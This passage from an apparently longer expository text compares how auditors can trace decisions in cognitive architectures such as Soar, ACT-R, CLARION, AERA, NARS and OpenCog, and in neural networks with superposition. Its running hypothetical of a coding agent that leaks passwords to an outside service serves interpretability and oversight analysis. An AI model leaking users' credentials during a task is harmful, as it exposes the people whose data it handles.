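2. *Elaboration.* Every rule whose conditions match fires, in parallel with the others. One rule proposes reading the file and another proposes extracting a line. Further rules add *preferences*, which can reject an operator, rank it above another, mark it as best or worst, or give it a number.
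3. *Selection.* When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure combines the preferences and picks one operator.
4. *Application.* Rules for the chosen operator fire and write a command into working memory.
5. *Output.* Soar sends the command to the module that carries it out.

If one of the agent's rules rejects any operator that copies passwords, the auditor can fully explain why the agent extracted one line. The rule rejected the alternative because working memory recorded that the file held passwords. She can test this explanation by deleting the rule, repeating the cycle and checking that the agent no longer has a reason to prefer one operator over the other.

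In that case the agent reaches an *impasse*. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) notes that Soar records the kind of impasse, such as a tie between operators or a conflict between preferences. Soar then opens a *substate*, a temporary workspace with access to the original situation, and runs the same decision cycle there. The agent might imagine the result of each operator, find that reading the whole file would send passwords to an outside service, and create a preference for extracting one line, which settles the original choice. Soar then deletes everything in the substate except the result.

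Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that complex thought in both architectures comes from sequences of basic cycles, with no extra modules for planning, language or reflection. An auditor looking for a planning module in either one would therefore not find it. Most of Soar's named parts are what Fodor called horizontal faculties, such as memory, which every skill uses.

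Decisions can also contain smaller decisions. In one of Laird's examples, a robot has an operator for moving a block. The robot carries it out in a substate by picking the block up and putting it down, and each of these consists of smaller movements of the gripper. An auditor may trace a wrong choice of block to the top-level decision, but has to examine the lower levels to find out why the robot dropped the right one.

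### What the trace keeps

The reasons for a Soar decision exist while the agent runs, but the auditor can read them afterwards only if somebody recorded them. The reference page for Soar's *trace* command lists five levels of detail, and each level in this table includes the ones above it.

| Level | What Soar adds to the printout | What the auditor learns about the file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | Operator decisions and states | The agent opened a substate, then chose to extract one line |
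| 2 | Phases of the cycle | When in the cycle this happened |
| 3 | Names of rules as they fire and retract | Which rule favoured extracting one line |
| 4 | Changes to working memory | Which facts the rules added or removed |
| 5 | Preferences | What each rule contributed for or against each operator |

With the default setting, she would see the choice but not the rule behind it. Even level 5 omits how numerical scores are calculated and how learning changes them. A developer has to turn on those records separately.

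Soar's *episodic memory* stores a snapshot of the agent's situation after each decision, but according to Laird's comparison, the snapshots leave out substates. The agent could therefore remember that it extracted one line without remembering the imagined leak that led it to do so. A developer can prevent this loss by recording the whole run.

### A rule that replaces the reasoning

Soar can learn from an impasse so that it does not have to resolve the same one again. This process, called *chunking*, traces the result of a substate back through the rules that produced it. The facts from outside the substate on which those rules depended become the conditions of a new rule. For example, the file agent might learn to prefer extracting one line whenever a file holds passwords and the agent's text goes to an outside service. The next time, this rule would fire immediately. The auditor could still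 read the facts that mattered, but the steps connecting them to the choice would no longer occur.

*Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual, reports that a single learned rule can replace hundreds of rule firings in some real-world agents. Developers can recover the replaced steps with Soar's *explain* command, which keeps a detailed record of how a rule was formed if they request one. In the chapter's worked example, a robot has learned a rule with 14 conditions and two actions for moving its gripper above a block, and a user can step back through the five rule firings it summarises. According to the same chapter, the current method of chunking makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed", but the rules are much more general. An arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules under an older version of Soar learns only eight under a newer one.

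A learned rule may also omit a condition that mattered. Soar's designers originally left most preferences between operators out of the backward analysis because they assumed these affect how quickly an agent finds a result, not whether the result is correct. The manual gives a counterexample in which an agent marks one operator as the worst and so tries it only after all the others have failed. The result may be correct only because the others failed, but the learned rule doesn't include that condition. Soar can now trace the preferences that mattered. Without this tracing, an auditor could correctly identify the learned rule as the cause of a later action and still misunderstand why the original reasoning had worked.

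### Numbers left behind by rewards

Chunking at least produces conditions that a person can read, whereas *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts an agent's behaviour in response to rewards, changes only numbers. In Soar, rules can attach numbers to an operator, which are added to get its score.

The manual chapter Soar's *Reinforcement Learning* works through one update. Two rules give an operator 2.3 and −1, for a score of 1.3. The agent selects it, receives a reward of 1.0, and next selects an operator with a score of 0.5. With the default learning rate of 0.3, and a discount of 0.9 on the later score, the change is

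0.3 × (1.0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 1.3) = 0.045

Soar divides this adjustment equally between the two rules, even if the feature that led to the reward appears in only one rule's conditions. The rules now contribute 2.3225 and −0.9775.

After many updates, a developer can tell little about a learned number's history from its current value. *Part VI* of the Soar tutorial describes an agent that receives a reward of 1 for moving right and −1 for moving left. A first move to the right raises the number for that direction from 0 to 0.3. When a developer prints the learned rules, Soar shows the current number and how many times it has changed. If the rewards for moving right varied, a reward of 0 followed by 1 would produce the same printout as a reward of 1 followed by 0.3, because both would leave the number at 0.3 after two updates.

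*Self-Explaining Artificial Intelligence*, a master's thesis at Reykjavik University (Rörbeck, 2022), argues that Soar's actions would be easy to link to rules, but that it would be quite difficult to trace where the rules came from and how they connect to preferences for certain actions, because reinforcement learning leaves little that an explanation can use. The thesis bases this on Soar's design and does not test an agent. It favours two rival systems, one from the research group of its supervisor, Thórisson. Its criticism seems right for the numeric preferences that reinforcement learning adjusts, but too harsh for rules learned by chunking, which the *explain* command can trace. A developer could log every reward from the start, but the explanation for a preference that has changed 10,000 times would then consist of 10,000 small causes.

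Developers can limit how much depends on these numbers. Soar uses them only when the other preferences leave a choice open, so a rule that rejects copying passwords would override any learned tendency to read whole files. An auditor could check that rule without explaining the numbers.

Even a perfect record of a run can trace some choices only to a random draw. In one run of the tutorial, the agent moves right twice and then left, although right has the higher number. With the tutorial's settings, Soar picks the operator with the highest number 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random, to test whether another option turns out better. With two directions available, the agent will therefore take the direction with the lower number about once in 20 choices.

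### Buffers and utilities in ACT-R

John Anderson and his colleagues developed ACT-R mainly to model human thought. It has separate modules for vision, movement, goals and factual memory. Each module has a *buffer* that holds a small bundle of information, and the rules that coordinate the modules can read and change only the buffers. To retrieve a fact, a rule places a request instead of searching the memory module itself, and the module returns one matching item. The buffers are the kind of narrow interface that engineers want between modules. Only one rule fires at a time, so an auditor with a record of the buffers' contents and the rules that fired can follow every step.

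If several rules match, ACT-R adds random noise to each rule's *utility* and fires the one with the highest total. In the version that Langley and colleagues describe, the utility of a rule is

U = P × G − C

where P is the estimated probability of reaching the goal, G is the value of the goal and C is the expected cost in time. Suppose obtaining the token is worth 20. Reading the whole file has a 95 per cent chance of success and a cost of 2, so its utility is 17. Extracting one line has a 90 per cent chance and a cost of 4, which gives 14. Unless the noise makes up the difference of 3, the agent reads the whole file. This is a good explanation of the choice. The whole file was quicker and more reliable, and the risk to the passwords did not enter the calculation.

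The later version in Laird's comparison gives the auditor less information. Utilities come from rewards, and each reward updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward. If the agent reads the file, copies out the token and then passes a test, the reward also raises the utility of the rule that read the file. That utility then partly reflects the results of later rules, and the auditor no longer has separate figures for success and cost to explain it.

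The agent cannot report these numbers either. Laird describes a "wall" between the information that rules can use and the numbers the architecture maintains in the background. An outside inspector can therefore read a utility that the agent's own rules cannot. Laird considers letting agents read such numbers without changing them, and points out that they would then need knowledge of what the numbers mean.

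Even when an answer comes from a named module, its source within that module can be unclear. ACT-R's memory can return a single stored item, selected according to how recently and how often the agent has used it, the current context and noise. It can also *blend* several matching items into a weighted average. If the agent remembers one download that took 2 seconds and another that took 6, with weights of 75 and 25 per cent, it may estimate 3 seconds. No stored memory contains that figure, so an auditor can trace the estimate to the memory module but not to a single memory.

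ACT-R has its own way of shortening a chain of reasoning, called *production compilation*. It combines two rules that fire one after the other and removes any memory retrieval between them. If one rule recalls which file holds the token and the next opens that file, the combined rule opens the file directly. The new rule starts with a low utility, but repetition raises that utility until the agent prefers the new rule to the original pair. If the token then moves and somebody corrects the stored fact, the agent may keep opening the old file, so finding the module that holds the fact would not be enough to change the behaviour.

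### When a readable rule describes a network

CLARION, an architecture developed by Ron Sun and his colleagues, has two levels. The lower level is a neural network that assigns a value to each possible action and learns from rewards. The upper level consists of explicit rules. Langley and colleagues excluded neural approaches from their review because these had not shown the breadth expected of a cognitive architecture, but they cited CLARION as a case where neural networks were important components of a larger design.

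CLARION can create the rules in its upper level from the behavior of the network in its lower level. When the network chooses an action that turns out well, the system writes a rule with the current situation as its condition and the successful action as its conclusion. It broadens the rule's conditions if the rule keeps working and narrows them if it fails. This process uses the network's actions and their results but doesn't examine its weights, so a rule may mention a file's name when the network was responding to the file's length.

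The rule didn't exist until CLARION extracted it from an action, so it can't have caused that action. It may affect later actions, since both levels can contribute to a choice. Suppose the agent scores each action by giving the network's value a weight of 0.7 and the rule's recommendation a weight of 0.3, and the rule recommends reading the whole file.

| Network's values (whole file, one line) | Scores with the rule | Scores without the rule | Did the rule change the choice? |
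|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.5 | 0.86, 0.35 | 0.56, 0.35 | No |
| 0.5, 0.8 | 0.65, 0.56 | 0.35, 0.56 | Yes |

In both cases the agent reads the whole file, and a rule for doing so applies. An auditor looking only at the upper level would give the same explanation for both, although the rule affected the choice in only one. She can tell them apart by deleting the rule and repeating the choice with the network unchanged. A rule extracted from a network is a hypothesis about why the system acted, and it needs a test of this kind before anyone relies on it.

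### Ymir and integration by hand

Designers can avoid the problem of learned numbers by writing the decision conditions themselves. Thórisson took this approach in the 1990s with Ymir, an architecture for face-to-face conversation. It controlled Gandalf, an animated character that answered spoken questions about the solar system. Perception modules posted events to shared boards, for example that the user had stopped speaking. Decision modules checked these boards and fired when their conditions held. Some handled quick reactions such as glances, while others decided more slowly what to say. A scheduler then turned their decisions into speech and movement.

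If such a character interrupts somebody, an inspector can identify the decision module that fired and read its conditions, but explaining why those conditions were met at that moment may take longer. The speech detector may have reported silence too early, or the signal that the user was still gesturing may have arrived too late. Each module is easy to read, but the mistake comes from the timing between them. Making the character wait longer to correct it might also cause awkward pauses elsewhere in the conversation.

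Ymir's designers had to write and connect all these modules by hand. Thórisson later argued that people could not build a general intelligence this way, because the number of interactions to plan would grow beyond what they could manage.

### Language agents

People write relatively little of a language agent's decision-making, and most of its knowledge is in one trained network. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers et al., 2023) proposes a way to describe these agents as cognitive architectures, with Soar as a canonical example of the older kind. The scheme includes a working memory for the current task, long-term memories for experiences, facts and skills, a set of possible actions, and a loop that proposes, evaluates and selects among them. Much of what passes between these parts is readable text. But the planner and the evaluator are often the same language model with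 different instructions, so parts that a diagram shows separately may share all their weights.

In the case of the leaked passwords, an auditor can use a log of these parts to trace the leak back to the command that read the whole file, and from there to the project's instructions. She could test whether the instructions led to that command by changing them and running the task again.

Next she would want to know why the assistant read the whole file when it needed only one line, but the log shows only which call to the language model produced the command. The input to that call contained everything available to the model, including the instructions, the earlier commands and their results, and the log doesn't record which of these affected the command. The conditions of a Soar rule, by contrast, list the facts that made it fire. She can remove one passage at a time from the input to see which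 ones change the command, but this won't show how the network used them. If the model wrote a plan first, the plan may include a reason, but she would have to test whether it was the real one.

Some recent designs combine a language model with an older architecture to make decisions easier to follow. In *NL2GenSym* (2025), a language model generates rules for Soar from plain-language descriptions. People can read those rules before an agent uses them, and Soar can record which ones fire. A reader can work out what a rule will make the agent do without knowing why the model wrote it.

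*CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation system that calls a language model while it is running. Soar makes the choice if its own rules are sufficient. If they are not, it reaches an impasse and queries the language model, and chunking turns the answer into a permanent rule. The impasse is useful to an auditor because it marks where Soar's readable rules were insufficient. A language model working alone would normally answer without marking that point.

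Suppose a customer asks such a system for running shoes, and the language model recommends a particular brand. The log of that conversation would show the impasse, the question and the answer. When a similar customer asks a month later, the new rule recommends the brand in one step, and the log contains no call to the language model. To find out why the system favours that brand, an auditor has to find the log of the first conversation, if anyone kept it. That log ends at a single call to the language model, as the coding assistant's log did. Replacing the language model would not remove the preference, which is now one of Soar's own rules.

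## Cognitive architectures for general intelligence without functional modules

In Soar and ACT-R, people choose the components, and learning changes only what the components contain. Thórisson came to think that a general intelligence would have to build much of its own structure as well. By 2009 he had spent about a decade on a method for assembling large AI systems by hand, and he judged it at best a linear improvement on ordinary software engineering.

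Some of the systems he built this way had 80 or more modules, most of them only a few pages of code. Each module expected data in a particular format, so the system could not rearrange its modules when it learned something new. Some modules, such as speech recognisers, came from other companies, and nobody on the project could look inside them. Rare, complicated interactions between modules also caused faults that the developers found hard to understand, and Thórisson reported that these problems grew exponentially with the size of the system. Even the people who wrote the modules found the whole system hard to interpret, although the modules were clearly labelled.

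He called this approach *constructionist* AI and proposed a *constructivist* alternative, in which developers write a small starting program, or seed, and give it some top-level goals. The system then writes most of its own code as it learns.

Thórisson wanted the components to be small mainly because such a system has to read its own code to improve it. He argued that larger and more complicated components take more intelligence to understand, and a system that has just started learning has little. He therefore proposed "white-box" components, whose workings are open to inspection. Each would perform one of a few basic operations and be no longer than a short function in an ordinary program. A complete system would contain hundreds of thousands of them.

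So these pieces are readable mainly for the system's own benefit. Thórisson (2021), in *The ‘Explanation Hypothesis’ in General Self-Supervised Learning*, went further and argued that a machine cannot learn widely different things without a teacher unless it produces explanations for its own use. He explicitly set aside explaining things to people. If he is right, every general learner will contain explanations of some kind, but they may be too long, or use concepts too unfamiliar, for a person to follow.

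Loki, an early system of this type built with a framework called Ikon Flux, ran in live theatre performances in Paris in 2005. Thórisson took Loki as proof that existing computers could run such a design, but he said it also showed that a lot of work remained on how to debug and analyse one.

### One model in AERA

AERA, which Thórisson developed with Eric Nivel and others, draws heavily on Ikon Flux. Its small pieces are called *models*, and each is a rule that one pattern of facts leads to another. Rörbeck describes the left-hand pattern as the supposed cause and the right-hand one as the supposed effect. Functions called *guards* calculate the details of one side from the details of the other.

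A simplified model for moving a robot's hand along a line might look like this:

| Part of the model | Content |
|---|---|
| Left-hand pattern | The hand is at position p, and the system commands it to move by d |
| Right-hand pattern | The hand is at position q |
| Forward guard | q = p + d |
| Backward guard | d = q − p |

If the hand is at 25 and the command is to move by −25, the forward guard predicts that the hand will be at 0. If the goal is to move the hand from 25 to 0, the backward guard gives the command to move by −25. If the hand was at 25 and is now at 0, the same model can also suggest a move by −25 as the explanation. AERA needs no separate modules for prediction, planning and explanation, because it does all three by running models in one direction or the other.

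Most models hold only under certain conditions, and AERA represents those conditions in further models. In Rörbeck's example, one model predicts that the command to grab will attach an object to the hand. Under a second model, the first applies when the hand is empty and at the same position as an object that is not a hand. AERA stores such a combination of facts as a *composite state*. Someone who wants to know why the robot predicted that it would pick up an object would need to see both models.

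The robot in this example, a simulated arm, starts with a cube in its hand and has to take a sphere to a certain place. It can move, grab and release. AERA works backwards from the goal by *chaining* models, so that the left-hand side of one model becomes a goal for the next. In the chain that Rörbeck reports, the goal of getting the sphere to position 15 leads to the subgoal of getting the hand to 0, which leads to the command to move the hand by −25. Reading the chain in the opposite direction explains the command. The system moved the hand by −25 to bring it to 0, as a step towards getting the sphere to 15.

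A user can look at these records in a visualisation program. For example, after the command to release, AERA predicts that the hand will be empty. The user can ask what produced this prediction, and the program shows the model responsible and the event that matched its left-hand side. Rörbeck calls explanations of this kind shallow. AERA has access to the same records, and Rörbeck considers it "quite conceivable" that it could learn to explain itself if it had that goal, but does not demonstrate this. Rörbeck also does not try to explain anything from AERA's most ambitious demonstration, in which it observed two people and learned to take part in a simulated television interview. Explaining why AERA asked a particular question in an interview would be a much harder test than explaining a hand movement.

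The chain is still valuable to an auditor even when a model is wrong about the world, because AERA actually used the chain to choose the command. Suppose a lamp happened to be lit every time the hand released something, and AERA learned a model in which the lamp empties the hand. If it then switched on the lamp to drop the cube, the chain would correctly show why it had done so.

A record of the models AERA used is less helpful when the problem comes from a model it never learned. If the coding assistant that leaked the passwords had been built like AERA, it might have had a model in which reading the file provides the access token, but none in which the contents go to an outside service. The chain would show the first model without revealing that the second was missing. The auditor would have to think of the missing model herself, then search the entire collection to confirm that it wasn't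 there. AERA also simulates several courses of action at each moment and commits to the most promising one, so she would need a record of the rejected alternatives to find out why the assistant had not extracted just one line.

Thórisson expected these designs to make advanced AI safer. In *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, a 2014 interview with Luke Muehlhauser of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he said that AERA was based on "explicit deterministic logic", in contrast to largely impenetrable networks. In a later answer, about future software with a sense of self, he said that people would be able to "open the hood and take a look inside", which they cannot do with a human being. He did not say that the second claim followed from the first, though it is natural to connect them.

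AERA's explicit logic helps people interpret it by looking inside. An AERA model refers to a hand and a position, while a single weight in a neural network refers to nothing that a person can name. Determinism does little to help, because a neural network also gives the same output if its weights, its input and any random choices stay the same. Even with explicit logic, AERA's models depend on what it has encountered since it started, so its designers can't know in advance which models they will find. Thórisson said that much work remained before he and his colleagues would understand how predictable the system was.

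### One set of inference rules in NARS

Pei Wang of Temple University avoids functional modules in another way, by giving his Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) a single reasoning engine. In the commentaries in *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy* (Duch, Tan and Franklin, eds., 2012), Wang explains that he extends the notion of reasoning to cover learning, planning and perceiving.

NARS stores knowledge as statements that relate one term to another, such as "robin → bird" (a robin is a kind of bird). A term can also stand for an action or a perceived pattern, and a statement can relate two events in time. NARS can therefore use the same kinds of inference to predict events, choose actions and learn. Given the statement that releasing an object is followed by an empty hand, it can predict an empty hand after a release. If its goal is an empty hand, it can use the same statement to choose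 to release. It can also arrive at that statement by generalising from several observed releases. Wang conjectures that the logic of sorting things into categories is also the logic of perception and action.

NARS treats none of its statements as certain. Each has two numbers attached, which Wang's logic defines in terms of evidence. If w is the total amount of evidence about a statement and w⁺ is the amount in its favour, then the frequency f and the confidence c are

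f = w⁺/w and c = w/(w + k)

where k is a constant, usually 1. Suppose NARS has come across 10 configuration files and 9 of them held passwords. The statement that configuration files hold passwords then has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/11, or about 0.91. If it had come across 100 files and 90 held passwords, the frequency would be the same but the confidence would be 0.99.

A deduction combines two statements, and its result has

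f = f₁f₂ and c = f₁f₂c₁c₂

Suppose a user tells NARS that a new file is a configuration file, with a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. NARS can deduce that the file holds passwords. The frequency of this conclusion is 1 × 0.9 = 0.9, and its confidence is 1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.74. That confidence corresponds to a w of about 2.8, the weight of fewer than three direct observations. Confidence generally falls as conclusions get further from the evidence, and an auditor can see how much it falls at each step.

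NARS can also combine evidence from separate lines of reasoning. Rörbeck gives an example in which it receives five statements: robins are birds, gulls are birds, gulls are swimmers, robins are similar to swans, and swans are swimmers. A user then asks whether robins are swimmers. Rörbeck does not give numbers, but if every input has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, the standard formulas produce these results:

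| Line of reasoning | Inputs used | Confidence that robins swim | Equivalent evidence (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robins are similar to swans, and swans swim | 2 | 0.81 | 4.26 |
| Gulls are birds and gulls swim, so birds swim, and robins are birds | 3 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 5 | 0.83 | 4.94 |

The second line is weaker because it generalises about all birds from gulls alone. The combined conclusion is false, since robins do not normally swim, and about 86 per cent of the evidence for it comes from the comparison with swans. In a case like this, an auditor can easily identify which inputs caused the mistake and how much each line of reasoning contributed.

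To avoid counting the same input twice when it combines evidence, NARS gives each input a serial number and attaches to each conclusion a list of the inputs it is based on. If a third line of reasoning also relied on the statement that swans swim, NARS would not add that line's evidence to the total.

This record has limits, because Wang designed NARS to work with finite memory and too little time. The list has a maximum length, so a conclusion that rests on very many inputs will lose some of their numbers. The list identifies the inputs but not the steps from them to the conclusion. NARS also discards low-priority statements, so an auditor might find the statement that robins swim, with a confidence of 0.83, after the statement about swans has gone. Many different histories could have produced what she finds, as with a number that reinforcement learning left in Soar.

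Limited processing time makes it harder to explain why NARS failed to use relevant information. NARS divides processor time among its tasks according to their priority, and the priorities keep changing. Its memory might contain the statement that a file holds passwords, yet it could act before using that statement in any inference. To understand why, an auditor would have to look at the priorities at that moment, which a list of inferences would not include.

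The words in a statement can also be misleading. According to Wang, a term in NARS gets its meaning from its experienced relations with other terms, not from an object outside the system. A person can easily read "robin → bird", but she understands it using her own idea of a bird. If NARS has mostly encountered birds in photographs of lakes, its term "bird" may have strong links to water and swimming. To know what the statement means in NARS, she would have to examine those links, which are spread across many other statements.

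### Several processes and one store in OpenCog Hyperon

OpenCog Hyperon, an open-source project led by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, has separate processes, but they all work on one store of knowledge, called the Atomspace. Its entries can be concepts, relations between concepts, or pieces of program code. Processes for logical inference, for evolving small programs and for directing attention can all read and change these entries. Goertzel hopes for what he calls *cognitive synergy*, in which one process gets stuck and another changes the store in a way that lets the first continue.

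Suppose an agent of this kind has to decide whether to share a configuration file. A process that looks for patterns finds that sharing such files has never led to a complaint and adds an entry, with a strength of 0.6, that they are safe to share. An inference process combines this with other knowledge and raises the strength to 0.8. An attention process then marks the entry as important because the current task involves files. The process that selects actions finds the entry and shares the file.

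Each process has a name and a clear job, but none made the decision alone. Without the first, the entry would not exist; without the second, it might have been too weak to affect the decision; and without the third, the agent might have acted on something else. An auditor who disabled the processes one at a time could conclude that each was responsible.

She would do better to look at the entry itself. If she deletes it and repeats the task, and the agent no longer shares the file, she has traced the cause to the contents of the store. To find out how the entry got there, she would need a history of every change, including the old value, the new value and the process that made the change. The history would have to cover program code too, because code in the Atomspace can change while the agent is running.

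### Four requirements for a system that explains itself

A system that keeps records like these might be able to do some of the auditor's work for her. Rörbeck proposes four things that an AI system needs in order to explain its own beliefs and actions:

| Requirement | AERA | NARS |
|---|---|---|
| Process causal knowledge | Each model links a supposed cause to an effect | Only some statements about successive events are causal |
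| Inspect, evaluate and modify its own knowledge | It can read and change its models while running | It can revise what it has learned, but cannot permanently change its inference rules |
| Estimate its confidence in what it has learned | Rörbeck does not explain how AERA does this | Each statement has a frequency and a confidence |
| Reason about its knowledge and new input | It chains models forwards and backwards | It uses deduction, induction, abduction and analogy |

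The requirements come from Rörbeck's view that a good explanation of a complex task identifies causes and can be checked by experiment. For example, if somebody says that a door did not open because it was locked, one can unlock it and try again. The thesis concludes that neural networks cannot explain themselves and are at best interpretable, meaning that people can analyse them from outside. One reason it gives is that networks do not learn to perform complex tasks with many steps. That generalisation was questionable in 2022 and is untenable now that language models carry out long software projects.

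NARS has difficulty with the first requirement. Whenever one event follows another, it gains evidence that the earlier event leads to the later one. Storms often follow a falling barometer, so NARS could learn that a falling barometer leads to a storm, although the barometer doesn't cause the storm. Rörbeck acknowledges that statements in NARS are not necessarily causal, but the thesis has only a placeholder, "TBD: add example", where it should illustrate the problem. AERA's models are hypotheses about causes and can be wrong in the same way. A robot can test whether releasing an object empties its hand by trying it, but it can't test what causes storms this way.

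A system could meet all four requirements and still give false accounts of its own decisions. The requirements ensure that the system knows about causes and can examine and reason with that knowledge, but not that its explanation uses the same models or statements that produced the action. An AERA agent might share a file because of one model and later construct an equally plausible explanation from another. An auditor would also require the explanation to match the record of what the system did.

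Rörbeck also wants explanations while a system is still working, and criticises Debrief, an older tool for Soar, partly because users could question it only after a simulated run had finished. That limitation matters for a system that is supposed to learn from its own explanations, but it would not be a problem for most auditors, who do their work after the event.

The favourable assessment of AERA and NARS came from people close to both systems. Thórisson supervised the thesis, Wang was its co-adviser, and Patrick Hammer, who has also worked on NARS, sat on the committee. Their involvement doesn't make the analysis wrong, and the designers are well placed to know what their systems record. But Rörbeck measures an explanation by how well it achieves its purpose, usually improving somebody's understanding, and no outsider tried to use these explanations to understand anything. Researchers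 could test this properly by planting a false model in AERA and seeing whether auditors who had never used the system could find it.

### Autonomy scores and self-modification

One comparison may seem to offer independent support for these designs. In *Cognitive Architectures and Autonomy*, the review that Wang and the other commentators were replying to, Thórisson and Helgasson (2012) scored nine architectures out of five on each of four abilities: operating in real time, managing limited resources, learning, and improving their own ways of learning. Ikon Flux came first with 17 out of 20. NARS received 15, Soar 7 and ACT-R 6.

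The scores measure autonomy, and a system can be highly autonomous without being easy to understand. They are also the reviewers' own estimates, since no common test existed for systems built for such different tasks. Thórisson and Helgasson called the score for Ikon Flux merely indicative because nobody had yet evaluated its principles rigorously. Thórisson was meanwhile helping to develop its successor, AERA. (He had also created Ymir, which received only 8 points, so the scores did not favour everything he had worked on.)

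Several commentators disputed the criteria. Wang pointed out that one system may have a rule in its engine while another stores the equivalent rule as an ordinary statement. If both systems revise the rule, the criteria count the first as improving how it learns and the second as only learning. In the same collection, edited by Duch and colleagues, Ryan McCall and Stan Franklin doubted that an agent needs to change its own architecture, and warned that doing so while running could leave it inoperable. Thórisson and Helgasson replied that AERA can simulate a change and evaluate its effects before making it.

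A high score for self-improvement may even make a system harder to audit. ACT-R chooses among its rules by a fixed procedure, so an auditor can examine the same procedure that was in use during an incident. A system that rewrites itself may have replaced the models that caused the incident before the audit, so the auditor would need a copy from the day it happened. Wang holds that every system, however autonomous, needs a core that does not change. In NARS this core includes the inference rules, which an auditor can study once and rely on in every later investigation.

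### A hundred thousand readable rules

All these designs are based on the assumption that a system made of readable pieces will be easier to understand. Muehlhauser's *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems* (MIRI, 2013) questions whether this is still true of very large systems. A logical system with 200 rules may be more transparent than a Bayesian network (a set of variables linked by probabilities) with 200 nodes, but Muehlhauser asked what happens when each has 100,000. He noted that one can at least query a Bayesian network's beliefs about a particular subject, which isn't always possible with a logical system.

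Reading 100,000 rules at one a minute would be slow but possible, taking about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks. But the rules also form about 5 billion pairs, and any pair might interact in a way that can't be seen from either rule alone. Reading every rule individually would therefore leave most of the system's possible behaviour unexamined. Thórisson similarly warned Muehlhauser that experimenting on a complex system by changing one thing at a time soon leaves too many combinations to test.

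To explain one action, an auditor needs only the models that contributed to it, so a chain of six models is no harder to read in a system of 100,000 models than in a system of 200. But to find out whether the system would ever send passwords to an outsider, she has to consider chains it has not used yet. If any of ten models could achieve each goal or subgoal, a plan with five steps could take 100,000 different forms.

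Explicit rules help here because a computer can search those chains for one that ends with a password leaving the company. Some logical systems also allow *formal verification*, a mathematical proof that a system meets a precise specification. MIRI lists flight control and pacemaker software among the systems that engineers have at least partly verified. But a proof covers only what the specification states, and the people who write specifications cannot anticipate every situation. In one well-known industrial project, engineers applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the system. For a system such as AERA, which keeps learning new models, a proof about its current models may not cover later ones.

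NARS partly addresses Muehlhauser's point about asking questions. A user can enter a statement with a gap, such as "? → swimmer", and NARS will search for terms that fill it. However, the question starts a new round of inference, so the answer depends on the information the system has now and can process in the time available. That may differ from the information that influenced an earlier action.

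The pieces that a system builds for itself also lack descriptive names. In Rörbeck's example, AERA's composite states and models have labels such as S1 and M3. A person has to read S1 and the states it refers to in order to learn that it describes an empty hand at the same position as an object. This is manageable for a handful of states. With 100,000, somebody would have to sort them into groups and name the groups, and some might not match any existing human concept. Muehlhauser likewise observed that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no familiar concept may be no more transparent than a large neural network.

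Muehlhauser also asked how much of a system's transparency comes from the system itself and how much from the tools for inspecting it. A good visualisation program could group AERA's models automatically and label one group of 4,000 "file access". An auditor could then investigate a leak by reading 4,000 models instead of 100,000. But the label implies that the system does contain a module for file access. Before relying on the label, the auditor would have to check that the models in the group do little else and that models outside it rarely affect how the system handles files.

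## Measurements of modular structure in trained neural networks

Researchers have tried to measure whether trained neural networks have separable parts, and their answers depend heavily on what they count as a part.

Suppose a layer has two units and computes two functions, A and B, whose current values are 3 and 1. It stores A along the diagonal where both units rise together, and B along the diagonal where the first unit rises and the second falls. The units then hold (3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 and (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41. The table shows what happens to A and B when a researcher removes a unit or a diagonal.

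| Intervention | First unit | Second unit | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| Zero the first unit | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Zero the second unit | 2.83 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove A's diagonal | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B's diagonal | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 | 0 |

Zeroing either unit disturbs both functions, but removing one diagonal direction at a time gives a perfect double dissociation, in which each removal disturbs a different function and leaves the other intact. The modules therefore exist, but they align with the diagonals instead of the individual units.

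### More features than dimensions

When two features are represented by directions at right angles, removing one leaves the other unchanged. A network that represents more features than it has dimensions can't keep them all at right angles. Nelson Elhage and colleagues studied this condition, called superposition, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) to explain why single units in language models so often respond to several unrelated things. In one experiment, they trained a tiny network to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them, and they varied how rare the features were. They reported that when features are rare, a network can compress them further than a purely linear model could, but the features interfere with one another and the network has to filter out the interference.

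If the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, they are 72 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, with a value of 1, the reading along its own direction is 1, the readings along the two neighbouring directions are 0.31, and the other two are −0.81. The network can subtract 0.31 from every reading and set negative results to zero, which leaves only the first feature. If the first and third features are both present with a value of 1, the readings along their directions are 0.19, while the reading for the second feature, which is absent, is 0.62. The same filtering then removes the two features that are present and leaves the second. If each feature independently appears in one input in a hundred, two or more will appear together in about one input in a thousand, so the network rarely makes this mistake.

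Superposition differs from a lack of modules. The two-unit layer has as many dimensions as functions, so it has no superposition. Both of its units are still mixed because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, training need not choose directions that match the units. A network could also have both superposition and clean modules. For example, it might represent five features of language in two dimensions and five features of images in two others. The features would interfere within each pair of dimensions, but an investigator could still remove everything about images and leave language intact. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out that superposition can produce units that respond to one thing as well as units that respond to many, so single units are poor evidence either way.

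Superposition makes a network harder to read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, compares two ways of recovering features in theoretical models. A single linear readout that works for every combination of active features needs a layer whose width grows nearly with the square of the number of active features. A slower method, which searches for the smallest set of features that fits the activations, can work with a width that grows only in proportion to that number. Ignoring constants, 30 active features would need about 900 units with the first method and some multiple of 30 with the second. So if a linear readout fails, an auditor can't conclude that the information is missing.

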